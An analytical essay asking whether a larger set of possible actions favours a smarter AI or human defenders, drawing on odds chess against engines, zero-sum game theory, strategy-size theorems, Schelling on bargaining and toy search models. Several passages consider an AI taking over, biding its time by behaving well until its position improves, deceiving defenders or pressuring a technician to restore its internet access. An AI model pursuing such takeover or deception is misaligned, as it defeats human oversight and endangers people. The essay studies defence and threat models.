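# Does a Larger Set of Possible Actions Favour the Smarter Side or Also Help Defenders?

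## The question, and how chess with missing pieces raised it

People who argue about the risks of advanced AI often compare a conflict between humanity and a more capable AI to a board game between a weak player and a strong one. The strong player wins, so the comparison suggests that humanity would lose. However, the real world allows far more actions than any game. The set of all actions open to the parties in a contest is its action space. A page of rules can describe the whole action space of chess, but not that of a war or an attempt to seize a data centre. Some writers think this openness gives the AI a further advantage, because a more capable mind is better at choosing among many options. Others reply that humanity gains options too, including switching the AI off.

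### An amateur against Stockfish

Chess players have long evened out unequal matches by having the stronger player give "odds", which means starting without some pieces. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal used odds to test an analogy from Robert Miles, who explains AI safety to a general audience. Miles compared humanity fighting an artificial general intelligence to an amateur playing a grandmaster. According to titotal, Miles thought it pointless to go into the details of such a fight because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent".

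titotal was well placed to check because he is an amateur. He put his own rating at about 1100 on the Elo scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, where a master is rated near 2200 and Magnus Carlsen 2853. His opponent, the program Stockfish 14, has an estimated rating of 3549. The Elo formula gives the weaker player an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)), where d is the gap in ratings. With all the pieces on the board, a gap of 2,449 points gives titotal an expected score of roughly 1 in 1.3 million, but Stockfish lost nine games out of ten when it played without its queen.

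| Stockfish starts without | titotal's lead in material | titotal's results |
|---|---|---|
| a queen | 30% | won about 90% |
| two bishops | 18% | won about 50% |
| a rook | 14% | won about 2% |
| a knight | 8% | lost every game |

The samples are small. The figure for two bishops is based on four games that he describes, and the figure for the rook is based on a single win after about fifty attempts.

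He kept his pieces protected, tried nothing clever, and swapped like for like at every opportunity. Players count a queen as nine points, a rook as five, a bishop or a knight as three and a pawn as one, so Stockfish without its queen begins with 30 points against 39. Once all the bishops and knights have been swapped, the count is 27 to 18, and his lead has grown from 30% to 50% without his winning any more material. The swaps also help because they leave the engine with fewer pieces for setting traps. In effect, the weaker player, who had more material, was shrinking the action space until the engine had little opportunity to use its skill.

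### Engines trained to play without pieces

Stockfish is a poor stand-in for a clever opponent at a disadvantage because it chooses moves on the assumption that the other side will reply perfectly. When it is a queen down, it finds a refutation for every trap it might set, so it sets few and loses slowly. A strong human who gives odds instead keeps the pieces on, makes the position messy and waits for a blunder. After his long struggle at rook odds, titotal remarked that a grandmaster might do better than the engine there by choosing traps to suit the opponent.

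Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learned chess by playing against itself, made the comparison possible because volunteers trained versions of it for odds games. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) explains that without such changes, searching past a certain point makes the engine worse at odds chess. The engine searches a tree of possible continuations, and the longer it searches, the more weight it puts on the opponent's best replies. Playing a queen down against a fixed opponent, the engine with ordinary search won 35% of games when it examined 800 positions a move and only 25% when it examined 20,000. Joshi's remedy stops updating the engine's model of the opponent's replies after a small number of visits, so the imagined opponent can still make mistakes while the engine keeps deepening its own side of the search. With that change, the engine won 58% of games at 800 positions and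 82% at 20,000.

The difference was just as clear in games against people. When titotal looked for results at knight odds, he found a grandmaster who had won 80% of his games against Komodo, another engine. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) records an unofficial match at the same handicap in which a specially trained network beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman 14 times, drew twice and lost twice. Each player had fifteen minutes, with ten seconds added per move.

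Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who tunes and tests the odds engines, estimated in March 2025 how strong a human must be to break even with them at five minutes a player plus three seconds a move. The human would need a blitz rating on the website Lichess of about 2550 when Leela plays White without a queen, 3050 without a rook and 3200 without a knight. Carlsen's rating on that scale was then 3131, and titotal's was 1200. Kaufman recalled that a decade earlier people would have taken the idea of queen odds against strong players as a joke, and he concluded that chess is more complicated than they had thought.

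An earlier version of titotal's argument shows how large the misjudgement was. In *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, titotal used the usual value of a pawn to estimate that AlphaZero, whose design Leela builds on, would play at about 1500 Elo without its queen, so a grandmaster rated 2500 should reliably crush it. That might have been true of AlphaZero itself, which was not trained to play at odds. But Kaufman estimates that Leela, with such training, would break even at blitz against players rated between FIDE 2300 and 2400, about 800 to 900 points above titotal's figure.

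More recent results point the same way, though they depend heavily on the time allowed. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), Kaufman describes 31 games in which the engine started without a rook against strong club players and masters, who had ninety minutes each. Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. The five winners simplified into endgames, as titotal had, but they needed near-perfect play, and none won with an accuracy below 97% as measured by Stockfish. Kaufman estimates that Leela performed about 600 Elo points worse at this slow pace than at rook odds in blitz.

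The newest test, described in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), offered $300 to the first strong titled player to beat Leela over thirty fast games in which Leela played without a queen and the human without a knight. After the first 300 games Leela had scored over 86%, and the organisers lengthened the clock from three minutes to three minutes plus one second a move. Several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, won by 20 points to 14. Kaufman expects the engine's results to get noticeably worse with each extra minute on the clock.

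So titotal's numbers apply to Stockfish, and they greatly understate what skill can do from a losing position. His more general claim, that some handicap is too large for any skill, has held up much better. In the discussion under *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a reader who had played perhaps fifteen ordinary games of chess reports beating Leela after a handful of losses, when it started without its bishops and knights. The reader's explanation, which matches titotal's method, is that Leela had so few moves available each turn that a beginner could check that each one was harmless. The post itself warns that its statistics probably make the engine look stronger than it is, since people who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder handicap.

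### Skill, resources and position

These games help to separate three things that "advantage" can mean. Skill is the ability to find and choose good actions. The more skilled side is the one that is better at this, whatever else it has; in the AI case, it is the AI. Resources are what a side has to act with, such as pieces, money, soldiers, electricity or computer chips. Position is the situation when the contest begins: where the resources are, whose turn it is, and what each side already knows.

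Position can matter as much as the quantity of resources. Two bishops are worth only one point more than a rook, yet titotal won half his games when Stockfish was missing two bishops and almost none when it was missing a rook. A rook starts in the corner and does little until late in the game, so he was in practice playing Stockfish on equal terms through the opening, and by the time his extra rook could move freely, the engine had erased most of his lead. Moving first also gives a measurable advantage. For three-minute games at queen odds, the forum thread *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* gives a break-even rating of 2767 when Leela has White and 2607 when it has Black, with the same skill and the same missing queen in both cases.

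Defenders are the side that holds the existing position and most of the resources. In the AI case, they are humanity and its institutions. Their position gives them a home advantage, which consists of control of power, hardware and buildings, knowledge of their own systems, and the authority to make rules. Chess has almost no equivalent, because neither player owns the board or can change the rules during the game.

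In game theory, a zero-sum game is a contest in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. In an invented example, a thief enters one of two storerooms each night while a guard watches one of them. The north room holds three gold bars, the south room holds one, and the thief gets nothing if he meets the guard. A guard who always watches the north room loses a bar a night, because the thief learns to go south. If the guard picks at random, north with probability 3/4 and south with probability 1/4, the average loss is 3/4 of a bar whichever room the thief enters (3 × 1/4 in the north, 1 × 3/4 in the south). Choosing at random with set probabilities, so that the opponent cannot predict the choice, is called a mixed strategy. The thief can use one too, and if he goes north with probability 1/4 and south with probability 3/4, he gets an average of 3/4 of a bar whatever the guard does.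 The value of the game is this average result when both sides play as well as possible.

Chess players don't need to randomise their moves, because both can see the whole board, but the game still has a value in the same sense, which is the result when both sides play perfectly. For an engine that starts without its queen, that value is almost certainly a loss. Stockfish looks for the best result against perfect play, while Leela's odds networks try to do better than that by exploiting the mistakes a human will make. Resources and position determine a contest's value, and a gap in skill moves the actual result away from it. A conflict between humanity and an AI would not be strictly zero-sum, because both could lose, and both might prefer a bargain to a fight. The zero-sum case is still the simplest one in which to ask how much an extra option is worth.

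The storeroom game also has a fixed list of actions. In real life, the thief could bribe the guard, and the owner could move the gold to a bank. An open-ended contest has no fixed list of permitted actions for either side.

### Whom the openness helps

Near the end of his essay, titotal concedes that the real world has secret information, many more possible strategies than chess, new technology to invent, and defection and betrayal, all of which favour the more intelligent party. But he answers that the imbalance in resources could also be far larger than a queen. He writes that it is "hard to outthink a missile headed for your server farm", and that if people discover a rogue AI early, it might face the world's combined militaries while it still depends on humans for its electricity and servers.

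Those who think openness widens the gap in skill can build on the concession by arguing that each added action might be a strong move that only the better searcher will notice. A child can hold any opponent to a draw in tic-tac-toe because there are so few moves to consider, but chess has far more, and the world more still. Leela's record lends this some support, because experts badly misjudged what skill could do from a hopeless-looking position even though the rules of chess have been public for centuries. There is no reason to expect better estimates where there are no rules to study. One reader replied to titotal that the AI might be the one to launch the missile, and another that catching a deceitful AI early is itself a contest of intelligence. The engine at queen odds also has to play from its bad position at once, whereas an AI could behave well until its position improved.

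The opposing case starts with the options that board games exclude. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, point out that humans in a real conflict, unlike humans at a chessboard, can use every tool they have, including other AI systems. They think the contest to study is between an AI with its own long-term plans and humans helped by AI systems built for short, checkable tasks. Similarly, titotal suggests that a less intelligent but more controllable AI on humanity's side might help to beat a smarter rogue one. A losing chess player cannot consult a second engine, stop the clock for a month or remove the opponent's rook at will. Defenders with a home advantage may be able to take similar actions, some of which require authority or force more than ingenuity.

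Neither case follows from the number of actions alone. The bribe helps the thief only if he thinks of it and the guard will accept it, and the bank helps the owner only if he can get the gold there before nightfall. These conditions are easy to overlook in chess because the rules settle them in advance. The legal moves are fixed, and both players see the same board, so either could find a move that the other misses. A move takes effect as soon as the player makes it, while a government that wants to disconnect a data centre needs an order, people who will obey it, and time. A chess move also uses up only a turn, whereas cutting the power to a region would hurt the people the defenders are trying to protect. Outside chess, the dispute is therefore about which options exist, which side finds them, who can carry them out in time, and what a side loses by using them.

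## What new options do when both sides know them all

Suppose both sides in a zero-sum game know every option either of them has and can work out the best way to play. Neither side then gains anything by being better at finding actions, so a new option matters only if it changes the value of the game.

### Why an extra option cannot hurt its owner

In the storeroom game, the guard's best mix holds his average loss to 3/4 of a gold bar. If he gains a third action, he can ignore it and keep his old mix, which still limits his average loss to 3/4 of a bar whichever room the thief enters. This is true even if the thief knows about the new action, because the guard's guarantee doesn't depend on what the thief believes. The same reasoning applies when the thief gains an action. In a zero-sum game, an extra option therefore never makes its owner worse off.

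It may not make him better off either. If the guard can also stand in the corridor between the two rooms, and catches the thief half the time from there, he gains nothing, because he could already get the same result by tossing a coin to decide which room to watch. If he catches the thief 60% of the time from the corridor, his best average loss falls from 3/4 of a bar to 2/3. You can test whether a new option helps by playing it against the mix that the opponent already uses. Here the thief goes north a quarter of the time. Against that mix, a guard in the corridor still loses 3/4 of a bar on average if he catches the thief half the time, but only 0.6 if he catches him 60% of the time.

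A very large number of new options can be worth almost nothing for the same reason. Haugh and Wang (2024), in *An Empirical Bayes Approach for Estimating Skill Models for Professional Darts Players*, modelled darts as a zero-sum game, using the records of the top 16 professionals of 2019. They matched each player against a copy of himself. One copy could aim only at the centres of 61 target regions, while the other could aim at any square millimetre of the board, about 90,000 targets in all. The extra targets raised a player's chance of winning a single game by 0.2 percentage points on average, and his chance of winning a match of 35 games by 1.0 point. The gains were small because nearly all the new targets were close to an old one and gave much the same result. Haugh and Wang think even these gains are probably overestimates, because they assumed that players have no bias in their aim.

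The guarantee no longer holds when both sides gain options. If the thief discovers a cellar with another bar in it, the guard's old mix fails because it never watches the cellar, and he loses a full bar a night there. His best reply is to watch the north room with probability 5/7 and the south room and the cellar with probability 1/7 each. His average loss is then 6/7 of a bar, up from 3/4 before the thief found the cellar. Giving both sides new options can therefore leave the guard better or worse off, because his own new options can only help him and the thief's can only hurt him.

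In chess, rule changes that apply equally to both players can still shift the balance between them. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) tested several altered sets of rules by having the program AlphaZero play itself. The variants that produced fewer draws also tended to give White, who moves first, a higher average score. The paper's tentative explanation is that these variants have more dynamic attacking options, which are worth more to the player who already has the initiative. The scores come from a strong program's imperfect play, so they measure practical chances rather than the result each variant would have under perfect play.

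### A guard, some doors and the option to close

In a hypothetical game, an attacker picks one of n doors into a building and a guard covers one of them. The attacker gains 1 if his door is unguarded and 0 otherwise, and the guard loses whatever the attacker gains. If either side picks its door at random, the guard catches the attacker with probability 1/n, whatever the other side does. Neither side can guarantee itself a better result, so the value of the game, which is the attacker's chance of success, is 1 - 1/n. That chance is 50% with 2 doors, 67% with 3 and 90% with 10.

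Each new door gives both sides one more action, since the attacker can enter by it and the guard can stand at it. Both sides always have the same number of actions, but every new door helps the attacker, because he needs only one unguarded door and the guard can cover the new one only by leaving the others.

Now suppose the guard can also close the building for the night. Closing keeps the attacker out of every door, but everything the guard gives up by closing counts as 0.3 of a full loss. The value becomes the smaller of 1 - 1/n and 0.3. The guard can hold his average loss to either amount, the first by covering a random door and the second by closing. He can't do better by mixing the two, because against an attacker who picks a door at random, he loses 1 - 1/n on average when he covers a door and 0.3 when he closes.

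With two or more doors, the smaller number is always 0.3, so adding more doors doesn't help the attacker. It does make the option to close more valuable to the guard, saving him 0.2 with two doors and 0.6 with ten. If closing meant a loss of 0.8, the guard should keep the building open with up to four doors and close it with six or more, while with five either choice would be equally good. A defence that involves a large loss can therefore be the best choice when there are many possible attacks, even if it is a poor one when there are few.

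Closing the doors caps the loss only because it covers every option the attacker has. Suppose the attacker gains access to a roof hatch that stays open when the doors are shut. The guard can either close the doors or watch the hatch each night, but not both. If he closes the doors and the attacker uses the hatch, the guard suffers a full loss of 1. His best mix is to close the doors about 59% of the time and watch the hatch otherwise. The hatch thus raises his average loss from 0.30 to 0.59, and a second hatch would raise it to 0.71.

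| What both sides know to be possible (invented example) | Guard's average loss |
|---|---|
| 2 doors | 0.50 |
| 10 doors | 0.90 |
| 10 doors, and the guard can close them all for 0.3 | 0.30 |
| The same, with one hatch that closing does not secure | 0.59 |
| The same, with two such hatches | 0.71 |

Between the first row and the last, the attacker's list grows from 2 actions to 12 and the guard's from 2 to 13. The guard ends up worse off than he was with two doors, even though he gained one more action than the attacker did. If closing also secured the hatches, the lists would be just as long, but he would be better off than at the start. In all of these cases the attacker tries only one entrance a night, and the results would be different if he could try several at once.

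### How many defences a defender needs

A defender who faces a million possible attacks might need a mix of more defences than anyone could prepare to get the best result, but a short list is enough to come close. Lipton and Young (1994) proved this for both sides in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*. Each side chooses at random, with equal probabilities, from a list whose length depends on the logarithm of the number of actions open to the opponent. Ingo Althöfer found the same result independently.

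Let the losses run from 0 to 1, let V be the value of the game, and let the attacker have n possible attacks. The defender has a best mix, perhaps a very complicated one, that keeps his average loss to V or less against every attack. Suppose we draw a list of k defences at random from that mix, allowing repeats, and the defender then chooses each entry on the list with equal probability.

Against any given attack, each defence on the list suffers a loss between 0 and 1, and the expected loss is at most V because the defence came from the best mix. The defender's average loss over the list is then an average of k independent random quantities. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far such averages stray from their expected value, the probability that this average exceeds V by ε or more is at most exp(-2kε²).

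There are n attacks, so the expected number of attacks against which the list does this badly is at most n × exp(-2kε²). This is less than 1 when k is greater than ln(n)/(2ε²). The number of such attacks is a whole number for every list, so an average below 1 means that at least one list has none. That list of k defences keeps the average loss below V + ε against every attack.

| Possible attacks | Defences needed to come within 0.1 | Within 0.05 | Within 0.01 |
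|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand | 346 | 1,382 | 34,539 |
| A million | 691 | 2,764 | 69,078 |
| A trillion | 1,382 | 5,527 | 138,156 |

Going from a thousand attacks to a million only doubles the length of the list, but halving the margin quadruples it. The margin is a fraction of the gap between the best and worst possible outcomes, so if the worst outcome is a catastrophe, a margin of 0.1 still allows an extra expected loss equal to a tenth of that catastrophe.

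A short list of defences does not improve the value. With a thousand doors and no option to close, the value is 0.999, so even a guard who plays perfectly loses almost every time. A guard who stands at the same door every night comes within 0.001 of that value, because he can't lose more than 1. If new attacks push the value towards a total loss, the theorem only shows that the defender can get close to that bad result without much preparation. It applies equally to the attacker, who needs only a short list of attacks against a very large number of defences.

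The proof also starts from the defender's best mix, and to work that out he needs to know how each defence would fare against each attack. For a thousand of each, that is a million losses. Later work gave simple methods for finding the list, but they too require the full table of losses. In practice, errors in such a table can matter more than a shortage of options. Haugh and Wang had players choose their targets using a crude model of their own accuracy, which assumed that a player's throws scatter in the same way all over the board. This reduced the players' chance of winning a 35-game match by an average of 5.4 percentage points, several times what they lost by having 61 targets instead of 90,000.

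A defender who can wait to see the attack needs even less preparation. Lipton and Young show that if the smallest possible loss is 0, he can hold his loss to (1 + ε)V against each attack by preparing about ln(n)/ln(1 + ε) defences and using whichever works best. To come within 10% of V, he needs 73 defences for a thousand attacks and 145 for a million. They again prove this by drawing the defences at random from the best mix. Against a given attack, each defence has a chance of at most 1/(1 + ε) of losing (1 + ε)V or more, and the defender loses that much only if every defence on the list does. But he has to recognise the attack and have the right defence ready in time.

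### When a larger machine beats a smaller one

A more capable opponent might also win by following more complicated plans and spotting patterns in what the other side does. Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, studied how much more complicated those plans have to be. In his model, each side plays through a finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states, which is called its size. The current state determines the machine's action, and the opponent's action then determines the next state. For example, a machine with two states can guard the left door until an attacker tries the right one, then guard the right door from then on.

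The two machines play the same zero-sum game forever, and the result is the average over all rounds. Each side can choose its machine at random from those within its size limit. Let the smaller limit be n states and the larger Q(n). Ben-Porath proved that if ln Q(n) divided by n tends to 0 as n grows, the value of the repeated game tends to the value of a single round. Any polynomial meets this condition, so even the advantage of having n^10 states against n tends to 0 as n grows.

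The two-door game shows why. The attacker tosses a coin n times, writes down the sequence of doors and builds a machine with n states that repeats it for ever. The guard's machine begins each repetition in one of its Q(n) states. For any one starting state, the probability that the random sequence suits the guard's machine falls exponentially with n. Multiplying this probability by the number of starting states gives an upper bound on the probability that the sequence suits the machine from at least one of them, and this bound still tends to 0 unless Q(n) grows exponentially. The proof of the Lipton-Young theorem uses the same step, multiplying a tiny chance of failure by the number of ways the opponent could exploit one.

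The larger machine does win if it has enough states. It can contain a winning reply to every machine of n states, play until the opponent's actions reveal which machine it faces, and use the reply to that machine from then on. Ben-Porath shows that about exp(c × n × ln n) states are enough, where c is a constant. The smaller machine's owner then gets only what they could have got by announcing a single action in advance. In the two-door game, this means the guard catches the attacker in practically every round.

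Later authors found that a smaller advantage is enough. Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, found that when each side has two actions, a machine with about 2^n states can in effect predict the moves of a machine with n states. In games with more actions, the 2 is replaced by the number of actions available to the side with fewer. Makarov (2020), in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, studied a game equivalent to the two-door one. He proved that a single machine with about 2^n states, times a polynomial in n, beats every n-state machine in all but finitely many rounds, and that no machine with far fewer than 2^n states can do so. 2^n is about a million when n is 20 and about 10^30 when n is 100.

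Neyman and Spencer show that a machine just below the 2^n threshold, with about 1.999^n states, still wins nearly everything. An advantage must be exponential to last as the machines grow, but how much a side gains from smaller exponential advantages remains an open problem.

These results are encouraging for the less capable side, but they hold only under narrow conditions. That side is protected because it chooses its machine at random and the opponent cannot see the choice. Ben-Porath also proves that an opponent needs only n states to win against a known machine of n states. An AI that could read the random sequence from the defenders' computers would therefore not need an exponential advantage.

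He also separates the complexity of a plan from the difficulty of finding it, and models only the first. Each side can consider every machine up to its size limit, so neither overlooks a good one. Payoffs are averaged over endless rounds, so no finite number of losses affects the result. This makes the average a poor guide to a contest in which one side cannot recover from a single loss. The smaller machine is assured of no more than the value of a single round. For a guard with ten doors and no way to close any of them, that means losing nine nights in ten.

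### When an option hurts its owner

The rule that an extra option never hurts its owner holds in zero-sum games, where the opponent gains by doing as much harm as possible. In most real conflicts, there are some outcomes that both sides want to avoid. In another invented example, a raider can burn down a warehouse worth 100 to its owner, at a cost of 5 to himself. If the owner has money, the raider can commit to burning the warehouse unless he receives 40, and the owner will pay. If a court has frozen the owner's money, the raider has no reason to make the threat, because burning the warehouse would cost him 5 and bring him nothing, so the owner is 40 better off without the option to pay.

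Having the money does not lower the amount the owner can be sure of keeping if the raider does as much harm as he can. But without the money, the raider had no reason to do that much harm. In a zero-sum game, the raider would gain 100 by burning the warehouse, so he would burn it whether or not the owner could pay.

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) built a theory on cases like this, in which "freedom may be freedom to capitulate". A time lock on a bank vault protects the staff because a robber gains nothing by threatening people who can't open it. Yale protected its teachers in the same way, with a rule that prevented them from changing a recorded grade. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) adds an old English law that made it a serious crime to buy off coastal pirates, and the secret ballot, which protects voters from intimidation because they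 can't prove how they voted. A technician who alone could restore an AI system's access to the internet would likewise be worth threatening, and a rule that required several people to agree would make him less so.

Giving up an option can also bring a direct gain. In one of Schelling's examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in all, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The tactic works only if the seller can see the bet and can't persuade the third party to cancel it. If the seller has already bound himself to a higher price, there is no sale. Timing matters for threats too, because once the raider has bound himself to burn the warehouse, it is too late for the owner to get rid of his money.

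Schelling also denies that intelligence, skill in debate, wealth or military strength are universal advantages in bargaining, and thinks they are often disadvantages. A sophisticated negotiator finds it hard to seem as obstinate as a truly obstinate man, and a threat of mutual destruction cannot deter an adversary too unintelligent to understand it.

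## Searching a larger set of options

The cellar in the storeroom game made no difference until the thief discovered it. When the sides have to find their options, the value of the game predicts the result less reliably, because it assumes that both sides play as well as possible. One side may find a strong option that the other misses, and this seems likely to happen more often in a larger action space.

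### From tic-tac-toe to the world

In tic-tac-toe, a child can draw against anyone, so extra intelligence gains nothing beyond a very low level of skill. In chess that level is much higher. Top engines draw most of their games against each other from the normal starting position, and some people suspect that the best engines could already draw against a perfect player, but no human is close to that standard. Some people think the level is higher still in the real world, and that humans there are like small children who keep forgetting how the chess pieces move. On this view, even a modest lead in intelligence would win from almost any starting position.

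The guaranteed draw at tic-tac-toe also requires both players to stick to the nine squares. Players at a real table could distract each other, bribe the referee or alter the board when nobody is looking. In that sense, a real game of tic-tac-toe has a larger action space than a game of Go played strictly by its rules.

Some writers on AI safety call a domain "rich", relative to a particular intelligence, if it meets two conditions. The first is that the action space is too large and irregular for that intelligence to search for all the best strategies. The second is that what is known about how the domain works gives no easy way to prove that an event can't happen or a goal can't be reached. Tic-tac-toe on paper meets neither condition. Chess meets the first, at least for humans, but its rules allow some firm proofs, such as that a bishop that starts on a light square can never capture a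 piece on a dark one. The physical world appears to meet both conditions, because almost everything in it interacts with many other things.

The condition about proof matters a lot to defenders. Closing the building capped the guard's losses only when he could be sure the closure covered every entrance. In a domain that is rich for the defenders, they may also be unable to foresee what a smarter opponent would do, a problem known as cognitive uncontainability.

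A large action space doesn't always reward skill, however. A lottery may offer a choice of a million tickets, but a clever buyer does no better than anyone else. Skill helps only if there are good options to find and some way of recognising them. Researchers can measure the effect of size in actual games, but a simple model makes it easier to see why size might matter and where the effect might stop.

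### How much a better search finds

The following model is only an illustration. Each option in a contest has a payoff drawn at random from a normal distribution (a bell curve) and measured in standard deviations above the average. A side's search capacity is the number of options it can examine before it must act. The more skilled side can examine 1,000 options and the other side 10. Each side examines options chosen at random, sees their exact payoffs, and uses the best one.

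Suppose the more skilled side can examine 1,000 options and the other side only 10. If only 10 options exist, both sides examine all of them and find the same best one, as in tic-tac-toe. With 100 options, the more skilled side examines them all and can expect its best to be 2.51 standard deviations above average, while the other side can expect 1.54 from its 10, a gap of 0.97. With 1,000 options, the more skilled side can expect 3.24, and the gap grows to 1.70. The gap is still 1.70 with a million options, because the more skilled side can examine only 1,000 of them, and the expected best of 1,000 random options doesn't depend on the size of the set they come from.

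In this model, the AI's advantage from search therefore stops growing once there are more options than either side can examine. A larger set of options does raise the limit on what extra search capacity can achieve. If the more skilled side could examine all million options, its lead would grow to 3.32 standard deviations.

The results are very different if payoffs are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few options are far more powerful than the rest. Suppose payoffs follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and an exponent of 2, so the chance of a payoff above x is 1/x². Half of all options then have payoffs below 1.42, but one in a hundred has a payoff above 10 and one in ten thousand has a payoff above 100. Under a normal distribution, by contrast, only about one option in 32,000 is more than four standard deviations above average.

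| Options that exist (invented example) | Gap between best finds, normal payoffs | Gap between best finds, Pareto payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 12.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.70 | 50.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.70 | 50.4 |

The gap levels off at the same point in both columns, but the same difference in the number of options examined matters far more under the Pareto distribution. The expected best of n Pareto options is roughly √(πn), so a side that examines a hundred times as many options finds one about ten times as good, here with an expected payoff of 56.1 against 5.7. The expected best of n normally distributed options grows only about as fast as √(2 ln n), so most of the benefit comes from the first few options examined.

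With a million options, the more skilled side finds the better option about 99% of the time under either distribution. Together the two sides examine about 1,010 different options, each equally likely to be the best of them, and the more skilled side examines 1,000 of them. The shape of the distribution affects only how much better its option is.

Helping the weaker side to search closes a larger share of the gap under the normal distribution than under the Pareto distribution. If new tools let it examine 100 options instead of 10, the gap falls by more than half under the normal distribution, from 1.70 to 0.73, but only from 50.4 to 38.3 under the Pareto distribution.

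Payoffs in a real contest have an upper limit, because no option can do more than win outright. A version of the model with this limit counts only the winning options. The next table gives each side's chance of finding at least one when there are far more possible actions than either side can search.

| Share of options that win outright (invented example) | Side that examines 10 | Side that examines 1,000 |
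|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 65% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 200 | 5% | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 1 in a million | 0.001% | 0.1% |

When winning options are common, both sides have a good chance of finding one, and when they are extremely rare, neither does. Better search makes the largest difference in between, when about one option in 200 is a winning one. So people who agree that the world is enormous can still disagree about how much its size favours the AI. Someone who expects the AI to find a single devastating weapon or an unguarded way into every power station is assuming that such options exist and are within reach of its search. Someone who expects it to gain a long series of small advantages is assuming something closer to the normal distribution.

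Defenders don't have to search for options they already have. Suppose that payoffs follow the Pareto distribution and the defenders know from the start of an option worth 60, perhaps because they control the building's electricity. If the more skilled side examines 1,000 options, its best find is worth 56.1 on average, but a few very large payoffs raise that average. Half the time its best find is worth less than 38, and it beats 60 only about a quarter of the time. A home advantage can therefore make up for a hundredfold difference in the number of options examined, provided it includes a powerful enough option that works when the defenders need it.

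The model leaves out several things that would change the numbers. Real options often resemble their neighbours, and when they do, the benefit of a wider search runs out sooner. In darts, for example, 90,000 targets were hardly better than 61. But a skilled searcher spends most of its time on promising options, as a chess engine does with moves. If it can tell which parts of a huge space are worth exploring, it may keep benefiting from a larger space long after a random searcher has stopped. The model also gives every option a fixed payoff, whatever the opponent does in reply.

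### Judging the options

A side can also lose because it fails to recognise a good option it sees. In a second illustration, both sides see every option but can only estimate the payoffs, which are again normally distributed. The more skilled side's estimates have a correlation of 0.9 with the true payoffs, and the other side's have a correlation of 0.5, where 1 would mean perfect judgement and 0 pure guesswork.

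Each side chooses the option with the highest estimate. If the estimates are also measured in standard deviations, an option that a side rates at z has an expected true payoff of z times the correlation. With a million options, each side's highest estimate will be about 4.86. The more skilled side can then expect a payoff of 0.9 × 4.86, or about 4.38, and the other side 0.5 × 4.86, or about 2.43. The gap is always 0.4 times the expected highest estimate for that number of options.

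| Options that both sides can see (invented example) | Expected highest estimate | Gap in true payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.30 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 1.95 |

This advantage, unlike the one from search, keeps growing with the number of options, but slowly. Even a trillion options would raise it only to about 2.8. It grows because a longer list contains more options that look excellent but aren't, and the side with poorer judgement is more likely to pick one of them.

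The gap can grow without end only if both sides can examine every option. If the more skilled side can examine 1,000 options and judges them with a correlation of 0.9, while the other can examine 10 and judges them with a correlation of 0.5, the gap reaches 2.15 at 1,000 options and then stops growing. Letting the weaker side examine 1,000 options without improving its judgement would reduce the gap to 1.30. Improving its judgement to 0.9 while it still examined only 10 options would reduce the gap to 1.53. Defenders who use AI tools to produce long lists of ideas would still be well behind if they couldn't tell which ideas were good.

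### Decisions that take years to pay off

Judging an option requires predicting its payoff. Barak and Edelman, whose essay introduced the contest between an AI and humans who have AI tools of their own, argue that better information processing helps less as the time horizon grows. They accept that future AI may far surpass humans at programming, hacking and much of science, where people can check work soon after it is finished. But they doubt that it would be much better at running a company or a country, because too many unpredictable people and events affect the result.

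Their main comparison is with weather forecasts. Over a few days, a complex computer model easily beats a simple rule of thumb. Further ahead, its errors grow until it does no better than the rule, which anyone can follow. They also quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who advises spending effort on questions of moderate difficulty, because simple rules are enough for the easy ones and no amount of analysis helps with the hopeless ones.

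In the judgement model, this means that both correlations fall as the horizon gets longer, and so does the difference between them. If they fell from 0.9 and 0.5 to 0.20 and 0.15, the gap with a million options would drop from 1.95 standard deviations to 0.24. A large action space then helps neither side much, because neither can tell which options are good.

Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI, including its strategy. An AI adviser can propose selling a product at a loss and explain that this should increase market share, and the human can check that reasoning. An AI chief executive might instead follow a plan that makes sense only as an enormous tree of moves and replies, like a queen sacrifice in chess, so the board would have to trust it blindly for years. They think such plans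 would rarely work outside games because the world is too unpredictable. They also point out that checking a solution is usually easier than finding one, which would let humans benefit from searches they couldn't carry out themselves.

They cite test scores from when Swedish men entered the army as evidence that long-range decisions depend less on information processing. Doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average and economists about 1.0. Mayors had scored 0.6 above average and chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees 0.85, although the executives earned three times as much as the doctors. If processing information were the key to leadership, they argue, leaders should come from the top 0.1% of scores, around three standard deviations above average.

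The inference is weak. Suppose that success as an executive depends equally on nine unrelated traits, one of which is intelligence. People three standard deviations above the mean in overall ability would then average only one standard deviation above the mean in each trait. Executives would have unremarkable test scores, even though a more intelligent executive with the same other eight traits would always do better. Executives' actual scores also rise with firm size, from 0.4 standard deviations for those with 10 to 24 employees to 0.85 for those with at least 250. And the scores come from a narrow range of human ability, so they can't show what a mind far outside that range would do.

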